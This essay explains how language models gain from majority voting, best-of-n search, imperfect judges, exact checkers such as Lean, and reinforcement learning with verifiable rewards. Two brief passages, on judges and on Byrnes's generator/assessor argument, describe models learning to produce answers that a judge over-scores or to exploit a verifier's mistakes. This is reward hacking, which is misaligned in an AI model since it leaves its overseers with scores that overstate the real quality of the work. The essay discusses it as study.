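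A majority vote can pick the right answer from several without a verifier, as long as the right answer is also the most common. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time. A vote among 11 answers is then right about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 answers about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, these figures fall to about 25% and 2%, so extra votes make the result worse.

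When wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can win with a much smaller share of the votes. An answer that comes up 20% of the time will win a large vote if no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, but it will lose to a tempting mistake that comes up 30% of the time. In the film question from the forking experiments, a large vote would probably have found the right answer, although greedy choice missed it. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or names. It is hard to use for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely have the same wording.

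### Scoring steps and searching among them

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. A whole solution is then right only 35% of the time. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, the model has to write 11 of them, or 110 steps. Now suppose a perfect verifier checks each step as the model writes it, and the model can try each step up to three times. The model then reaches the same 99% after writing about 11 steps on average, because it redoes only the wrong step instead of the whole solution.

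A step can be valid without leading to a solution. In the star-shaped graph puzzles, every path begins with a real link from the centre, so a verifier that checked only whether links exist would accept all five first steps. Tree search therefore needs an estimate of how each unfinished solution is likely to turn out, much like the value of the future, $V$, in the theory of exact prediction. One way to estimate this is to have the model finish the solution several times and count how often it succeeds.

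The program then extends the most promising partial solutions. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 complete solutions, but a program that keeps only the five best partial solutions after each step scores at most 150 partial ones. Beam search works the same way, except that it ranks partial texts by the model's own probabilities. Either method can discard the right solution early if it ranks partial solutions poorly.

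### Revising a draft

Best-of-n generates each answer independently, whereas a loop of proposing, checking and revising gives the model feedback on what was wrong with its last draft. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's account of working with GPT-5 on a problem in quantum complexity theory. Over several rounds, GPT-5 suggested something wrong, Aaronson explained how to tell that it was wrong, and the next suggestion was better. His explanations made him a very good verifier, because explaining a mistake narrows the search much more than simply rejecting the answer.

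A worse checker can make revision harmful. Suppose a model's first drafts are right 70% of the time, and each round of revision fixes 20% of the wrong drafts but spoils 10% of the right ones. Accuracy then settles at

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.1} \approx 67\%$$

which is slightly lower than where it started.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier can make two kinds of error: it can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. If it accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

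$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

A verifier with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. At $p = 0.2$, 100 answers include 20 right ones, of which it accepts 18, and 80 wrong ones, of which it accepts 8, so 18 of the 26 accepted answers (69%) are right. At $p = 0.01$, 1,000 answers include 10 right ones, of which it accepts 9, and 990 wrong ones, of which it accepts 99, so only 9 of the 108 accepted answers (8%) are right.

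Drawing more answers until the verifier accepts one doesn't fix this, because at $p = 0.01$ the accepted answer will still be wrong 92% of the time. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 11,000. On hard problems, where right answers are rare, an exact checker is therefore far more useful than a judge that is usually right. A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent checks with these error rates raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 8% to 45%, but asking the same judge twice may only repeat its mistake.

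Choosing the highest score can also make results worse as the number of tries grows. Suppose a model gives a right answer 20% of the time, and the judge nearly always scores right answers above wrong ones. The exception is one answer in 1,000, which is wrong but written in a way that gets the judge's top score. If a single such answer appears, it wins. The program therefore picks a right answer only if there is at least one right answer and no misleading one:

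$$P(\text{right answer chosen}) = 0.999^n - 0.799^n$$

| Number of tries | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 30 | 97% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The judge is excellent by ordinary standards, and an experimenter who tested it on a few hundred random answers might never see it fail. A search through many answers is much more likely to find the rare ones it scores too highly. Training a model on the judge's scores can also teach the model to produce such answers.

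### Models as judges of their own work

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognises good answers and how well it produces them. In the example with $p = 0.2$, if the model checked its own answers, accuracy would rise from 20% to 69%, a gain of 49 percentage points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gain would be zero.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends heavily on the task. Checking that 83 × 97 is 8051 is much easier than finding the two factors from 8051. But deciding whether a research summary has picked out the most important findings takes much the same judgement as writing a good summary.

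The research group Epoch AI tests models on this second kind of task with work its own staff do. In an October round, six models did 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

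On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, so they made little use of selection. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A program that used such a model to choose between the two would tend to keep the worse one, so the gap may be negative for these tasks.

The models may favour text that resembles their own, or they may write and judge by the same mistaken standard of good research. An experimenter could help to separate these explanations by rewriting the human work in the model's style without changing its content. If the model then preferred the human work, style would be the likelier cause.

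The second explanation would be a serious problem for any system in which a model checks its own answers. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are slips, which it accepts 10% of the time, and half come from misconceptions, which it accepts 95% of the time because the same misconceptions affect the check. If it also accepts 90% of right answers, then at $p = 0.2$ only 30% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 69% if it accepted only 10% of both kinds of wrong answer.

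### A proof with an exact checker

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem since 2008. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in the polynomial when that variable flips:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[(f(x) - f(x^{i}))^2\right]$$

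Here $x^{i}$ is the input $x$ with its $i$th bit flipped. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while the influence of $x_3$ is 0.01. The conjecture is that, however many variables a polynomial has, at least one has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the polynomial's variance and $d$ is its degree. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives a lower bound of $(v/d)^7$.

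The result matters for quantum computing because a quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading the most influential bit of the input, fixing that bit's value in the polynomial, and repeating. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. The theorem limits only the number of reads, not the total computing time, as Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

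David Turturean chose the problem and built the harness, the software that ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model. Some instances searched for existing ideas, and others proposed new ones, combined them and tested them. Instances also supervised other instances, so the model was both a generator and a controller during the search.

Lean, a proof assistant, made the final check. Its kernel, a program that applies fixed logical rules, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. For practical purposes $b$ is zero, so the formula gives 100% for any success rate. An accepted proof would be right even if only one in a million complete attempts were.

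The models worked on the proof out of order. Turturean's timeline lists seven main parts. The models first proposed an inequality for functions that take only two values, but the first parts they proved were two supporting results they had proposed later. They wrote the first complete proof on the third day. Its bound was much weaker than the final one, with an exponent of 22. While next working on related open problems, they lowered the exponent to 11 and then to 7. Lean accepted both versions, and having a reliable checker made it safe for the models to keep changing a proof that already worked.

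### What people added

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. If a definition were wrong, Lean could correctly certify a different theorem. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so people can read them carefully. Phiala Shanahan commented on the Lean version, and Jim Halverson of PSI audited the proof.

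Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the proof before understanding it: the Lean certificate and the experts who had already worked through it. Expert reading alone can take a long time to settle whether a proof is correct. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the same conjecture, but withdrew it after it turned out to be wrong.

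Four other researchers explain the new proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organise it around four main steps and explain how each extends earlier work. The central idea is to give each bit of an input a weight, so that changing any group of bits changes the polynomial's value by at most the group's total weight. Earlier researchers had shown that for a polynomial of degree $d$, the weights for each input can be chosen to add up to at most a constant multiple of $d^2$. The new part of the proof shows that when these totals are small, some variable must have a large influence.

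Blanc and colleagues accept a weaker bound to make the argument clearer. They also point out which parts were new. One of the four steps, for example, was apparently unknown even for simpler weights, where each bit counts as 0 or 1. They used Anthropic's public models to prepare the exposition, so this work wasn't purely human either. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), from the same month, takes a different route to the conjecture. Lean can accept both proofs but has no way to rank them by how much they explain.

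People have fallen much further behind in understanding some AI proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. That proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* the next day that almost none of the 372 proofs seemed to have been understood by anyone yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help".

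In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone reading one line per second without stopping would need about 200 days to finish it. People can't check every line, so confidence in the proof depends on Lean's kernel and on whether the formal statement is right.

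### Does the ability belong to the generator?

Making many tries and using a checker to remove the failures can explain only part of the success of best-of-n, because the generator must already make right answers reasonably likely. If each try is right with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $n$ tries is right is at most $np$, so 1,000 tries can raise the success rate by a factor of at most 1,000. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular 100-token proof about once in $10^{470}$ tries.

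Selection can contribute more when it happens at every step, because the gains multiply. With three tries at each of ten steps, the maximum gain is a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049. A step-by-step controller can therefore account for much of a system's success even though it writes none of the answer.

Some outside programs also do part of the work. In the room-swap test, for example, four models succeeded with 1,000 swaps only when an ordinary program applied the swaps they had listed, so the program did the tracking. Lean, by contrast, checked the Aaronson–Ambainis proof but didn't supply its ideas, which came from the models and the earlier mathematics they drew on.

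Chávez-Autor (2025), in *Artificial Creativity*, argues that current language models are good at continuing text but lack an internal judge. The proposed remedy has a generator, a critic that scores its candidates, and a "gain controller" that adjusts the temperature according to how the scores compare with expectations. The proposal comes without experiments. The Aaronson–Ambainis run is evidence against a strict version of the claim that models lack an internal judge, since instances of one model both proposed ideas and tested them. But the instances worked within PSI's harness, and Aaronson doesn't know how much the harness contributed compared with the model.

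Chávez-Autor suggests removing one part at a time to find out what it contributes, and the same approach could help here. Researchers could give the model the same amount of computation without the harness, then run the harness with a weaker model. If the stronger model still found the proof without the harness and the weaker one failed even with it, most of the ability would come from the generator.

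## How training moves the choice into the network

A best-of-n program has to generate and score a new batch of answers for every question. Reinforcement learning instead uses a verifier's scores during training to change the model's weights. The model then writes good answers more often on its first try, even with no verifier running.

### From verdicts to habits

When a program can check the answers, as in maths or programming, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one question. Each answer gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then a score

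$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, it scores about 2.6 and each wrong answer scores about −0.4. Training makes the tokens in the right answer more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these scores. Every token in an answer gets the same score whether or not it mattered, so the useful choices stand out only over many answers.

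If all of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the hardest problems, the ones that would extend its abilities.

Researchers sometimes add a penalty for drifting from the base model. The aim is then to find the distribution $p$ with the highest value of

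$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \text{base})$$

where the first term is the average reward, the KL divergence measures the drift, and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

$$\text{new}(y) = \frac{\text{base}(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

where $y$ is a complete answer and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, we can rewrite the quantity above as $b \log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \text{new})$. The first term is fixed, and the KL divergence is zero when $p$ equals the new distribution and positive otherwise.

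Suppose the base model gives the right answer 10% of the time, the reward for it is 1 and $b$ is 0.5. The right answer's weight is $0.1 \times e^2$, or about 0.74, while the wrong answers keep a total weight of 0.9. The right answer's probability rises to 0.74 / 1.64, or 45%. A weaker penalty of $b = 0.2$ would raise it to 94%.

The change also affects the first token. Suppose the base model starts with A or B equally often, and 20% of the answers that start with A are right but none that start with B are. With $b = 0.5$, the trained model starts with A about 69% of the time. Training has built the value of what follows each opening into the token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to compare the two openings as it writes.

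Under the formula, this kind of training can't change the relative probability of two right answers with the same reward, and it raises an answer with a probability of one in a million only to about seven in a million at $b = 0.5$. In practice, the model might never write such a rare answer during training, and training uses only what the model writes.

Many recent experiments drop the penalty. Any distribution that contains only right answers then gets the maximum reward, so the final distribution depends on which right answers training happens to find and reinforce first.

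### What the base model can do with many tries

If training only shifts probability among answers the base model could already write, the base model should catch up with the trained model when given enough tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ answers is right. When $k$ is large, pass@k barely distinguishes a model that solves a problem reliably from one that solves it rarely.

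The trained models did much better with one try per problem, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the maths competition AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved in a set of school maths questions, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du also found that a trained model's answers clustered among those to which its base model assigned the highest probability. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, a method called distillation, beat its base model at every number of tries, so the test can detect when training expands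 what a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Others have argued that losses on some problems hide gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it would almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't improve success within 256 tries, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. On two maths tests, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average one-try accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

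Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. The model began solving some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Luck could account for some of the gains, since a model with a true success rate of 0.2% on a problem would fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

Training only on problems the model had failed eight times out of eight raised its 256-try score above the base model's on difficult tests. Unlike GRPO, the method penalises wrong answers even when every answer is wrong, which shifts probability towards answers the model hasn't tried. The full method gives the most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves.

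Zhang and colleagues provide another kind of evidence with a hybrid in which a base model writes most of the text and its trained version supplies a few of the tokens. The table compares results from the three studies.

| Source and test | Model | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Omni-MATH | Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| | After 450 steps of GRPO | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 53.3% |
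| | GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| | More weight on unsolved problems | 9.9% | 63.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME 2022–2025 | Base | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| | GRPO | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| | Hybrid | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The new method's gain on AIME 2025 is only three problems out of 30, and on three other maths tests its 256-try score was within half a point of the base model's. Chance could explain the hybrid's lead over the base model, but probably not its lead over the trained model. Still, the hybrid result suggests that the trained model has learned useful choices, but that its lack of variety keeps it from solving more problems with them.

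The largest gain came from combining reinforcement learning with a teacher. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found about 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on worked solutions in a prescribed style, and then used GRPO. Across five models, this raised the average 256-try score by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues already accept that a teacher can add new methods, so this result is more a way around the limit they found than evidence against it.

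### When reliability becomes a new ability

Greater reliability is harder to distinguish from new ability on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million tries. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the whole problem about 12% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but before the training it almost never solved the whole problem.

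Experiments on combining skills have had mixed results. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights got 69% right, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With reinforcement learning alone, models learned to handle more numbers and new calculation structures. They mastered balanced structures such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ first and continued to struggle with ones like $a-(b\times(c+d))$. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k doesn't reveal this kind of learning.

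*OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer. Models improved at separate maths skills, but training on greatest common divisors and polynomial roots didn't help with problems that combined the two. When a problem needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens choices where the base model already succeeds but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability. This fits most of the results, but many of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so they don't establish a limit for the largest systems.

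### Learning when to use a skill

Training might improve a model's individual skills, or it might improve its timing in using them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate these by making base models reason like their trained versions without changing the base models' weights:

1. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, based on its activations. These categories represent operations such as checking a result, setting a subgoal or going back to an earlier step.
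2. For each category, they learned a vector that pushes the base model towards the trained model's next token when they add it to the base model's activations.
3. The base model then wrote new answers. Wherever the two models preferred different tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add, and a small extra network set its strength.

For four models that had learned by reinforcement learning alone, steering only about 5–12% of the base models' tokens recovered an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models. On the maths test MATH500, for example, steering raised a 32-billion-weight base model's accuracy from 61% to 82%, while its trained version scored 96%.

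The method recovered only 11% of the gap for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation also changes the operations. They acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for these models.

Control experiments show that both the vectors and the choice among them matter. In the two pairs of models tested, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing a category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

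So reinforcement learning seems to produce something like a controller for existing skills. But in this experiment the trained model read the whole text and helped make the decision at every steered token, so the controller was a complete language model. The vectors also came from training on the trained model's token choices. There were too few vectors to store whole solutions, but they could have carried over some improvements in skill.

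Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that good control takes more than adding words that signal reflection, such as "Wait". Their trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but making the base model write it at fixed trigger points reduced its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. In a sample of the hybrid's successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. Using the base model's top choice of token wherever the two models disagreed, after the same opening word, gave 14.7% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for the hybrid, so the trained model's choice of words matters as well as its timing.

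*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Venhoff's for arithmetic. It reports that training improved behaviour by changing the probabilities of the model's outputs, not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

### Are the generator and controller separate?

The distinction between proposing and choosing draws on an idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retentions in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he argued that every real gain in knowledge requires a source of variations, a consistent way to select among them and a way to keep those selected. "Blind" means that the variations are produced without advance knowledge of which will succeed, though they needn't be completely random.

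Campbell also recognised that people rarely search blindly. He argued that their shortcuts contain knowledge from earlier rounds of variation and selection. Reinforcement learning creates such shortcuts: the model samples varied answers, the verifier selects among them, and the changed weights retain what worked. Later answers are less blind, like those of the model whose success rate rose from 10% to 45%.

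#### Separate assessors in the brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a stronger separation in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). In his model of the brain, a thought generator proposes thoughts, including plans. Separate thought assessors predict consequences such as pain or a sweet taste, and the hypothalamus and brainstem use these predictions to judge each thought. If they judge a thought to be bad, the generator tries another.

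Byrnes argues that the assessors and the generator need separate training signals. The assessors have to estimate how good a plan is, while the generator has to find plans with high estimates. If the generator's learning rule could also change the assessors, the easiest way to raise the estimates would be to make the assessors give every plan a high one.

If Byrnes is right, a system that learns to raise its own scores will deceive itself. RLVR avoids this because the verifier is outside the network, though the network can still learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Byrnes's argument doesn't imply that a learned assessor is always necessary. Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, which trains a second network to estimate future rewards. With one try, PPO scored 26.8% and GRPO 25.1%, so the learned assessor made little difference when a program could check the answers.

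One reader of Byrnes's series suggested that language models might have a generator but no assessor. Byrnes replied that human text comes from the whole brain, so a model that imitates it also imitates the results of human judgement. He said a person whose assessors approved every thought would talk without inhibition, and he didn't think language models wrote like that.

#### A predictor and its characters

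*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes a base model as a general simulator of whatever might have produced a text. The model can write both sides of an argument, and the wish to win belongs to each speaker rather than to the network. On this view, people control a base model by changing the evidence in the prompt about who is writing. For example, someone who wants the model to write a first therapy session could include a line in which the therapist asks the client's name.

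If this is right, a base model's apparent goals should change with the character, and later training should mainly make one character the default. Some findings support the second prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model's 16 answers to the same problem had 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model's had only 3.2. In Claude, post-training also gives the J-space the assistant's point of view.

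The formula for the best distribution under a penalty also fits this account, because it has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior and $e^{r/b}$ acts as evidence, so the trained model writes what the base model would predict given that the answer was likely to earn a high reward. Without a penalty, nothing in training keeps the model close to that prediction, so "simulator" becomes a less accurate description.

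A change of character also explains only part of the improvement in reasoning. The opening word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain on AIME, and the trained model's later choices added another 56%. A fuller description of a skilled mathematician might have recovered more. A stricter test of the simulator account would check whether a trained model's preferences persist when it writes for characters who should have different ones.

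#### Two functions in one set of weights

A third possibility is that proposing and choosing are different functions of one network. The blogger Raemon's essay *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?* gives an example of how choosing can become part of proposing. A toddler who has burned a hand on a stove first thinks of touching it again, then remembers the pain. Eventually the toddler stops thinking of touching it. Raemon thought that GPT-2, an early language model, lacked a check for bad thoughts because nothing later punished it for sloppy thinking. Reinforcement learning now provides that kind of feedback.

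If both functions use the same weights, experiments should sometimes disrupt one more than the other without finding a separate module for either. Word suppression in Claude fits this, because deleting an early representation of "France" made the model worse at avoiding the word but left it able to name the country. The steering experiments fit less directly, because the researchers created the division themselves by running two models side by side.

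Sharing weights doesn't conflict with Byrnes's argument about training signals. One network can learn to write answers from one signal and to estimate their accuracy from another, as long as the second rewards correct estimates rather than high ones. Researchers could test whether the two functions are separable inside a network trained by reinforcement learning by looking for an edit that makes it check its work at the wrong moments without making the checks less accurate.
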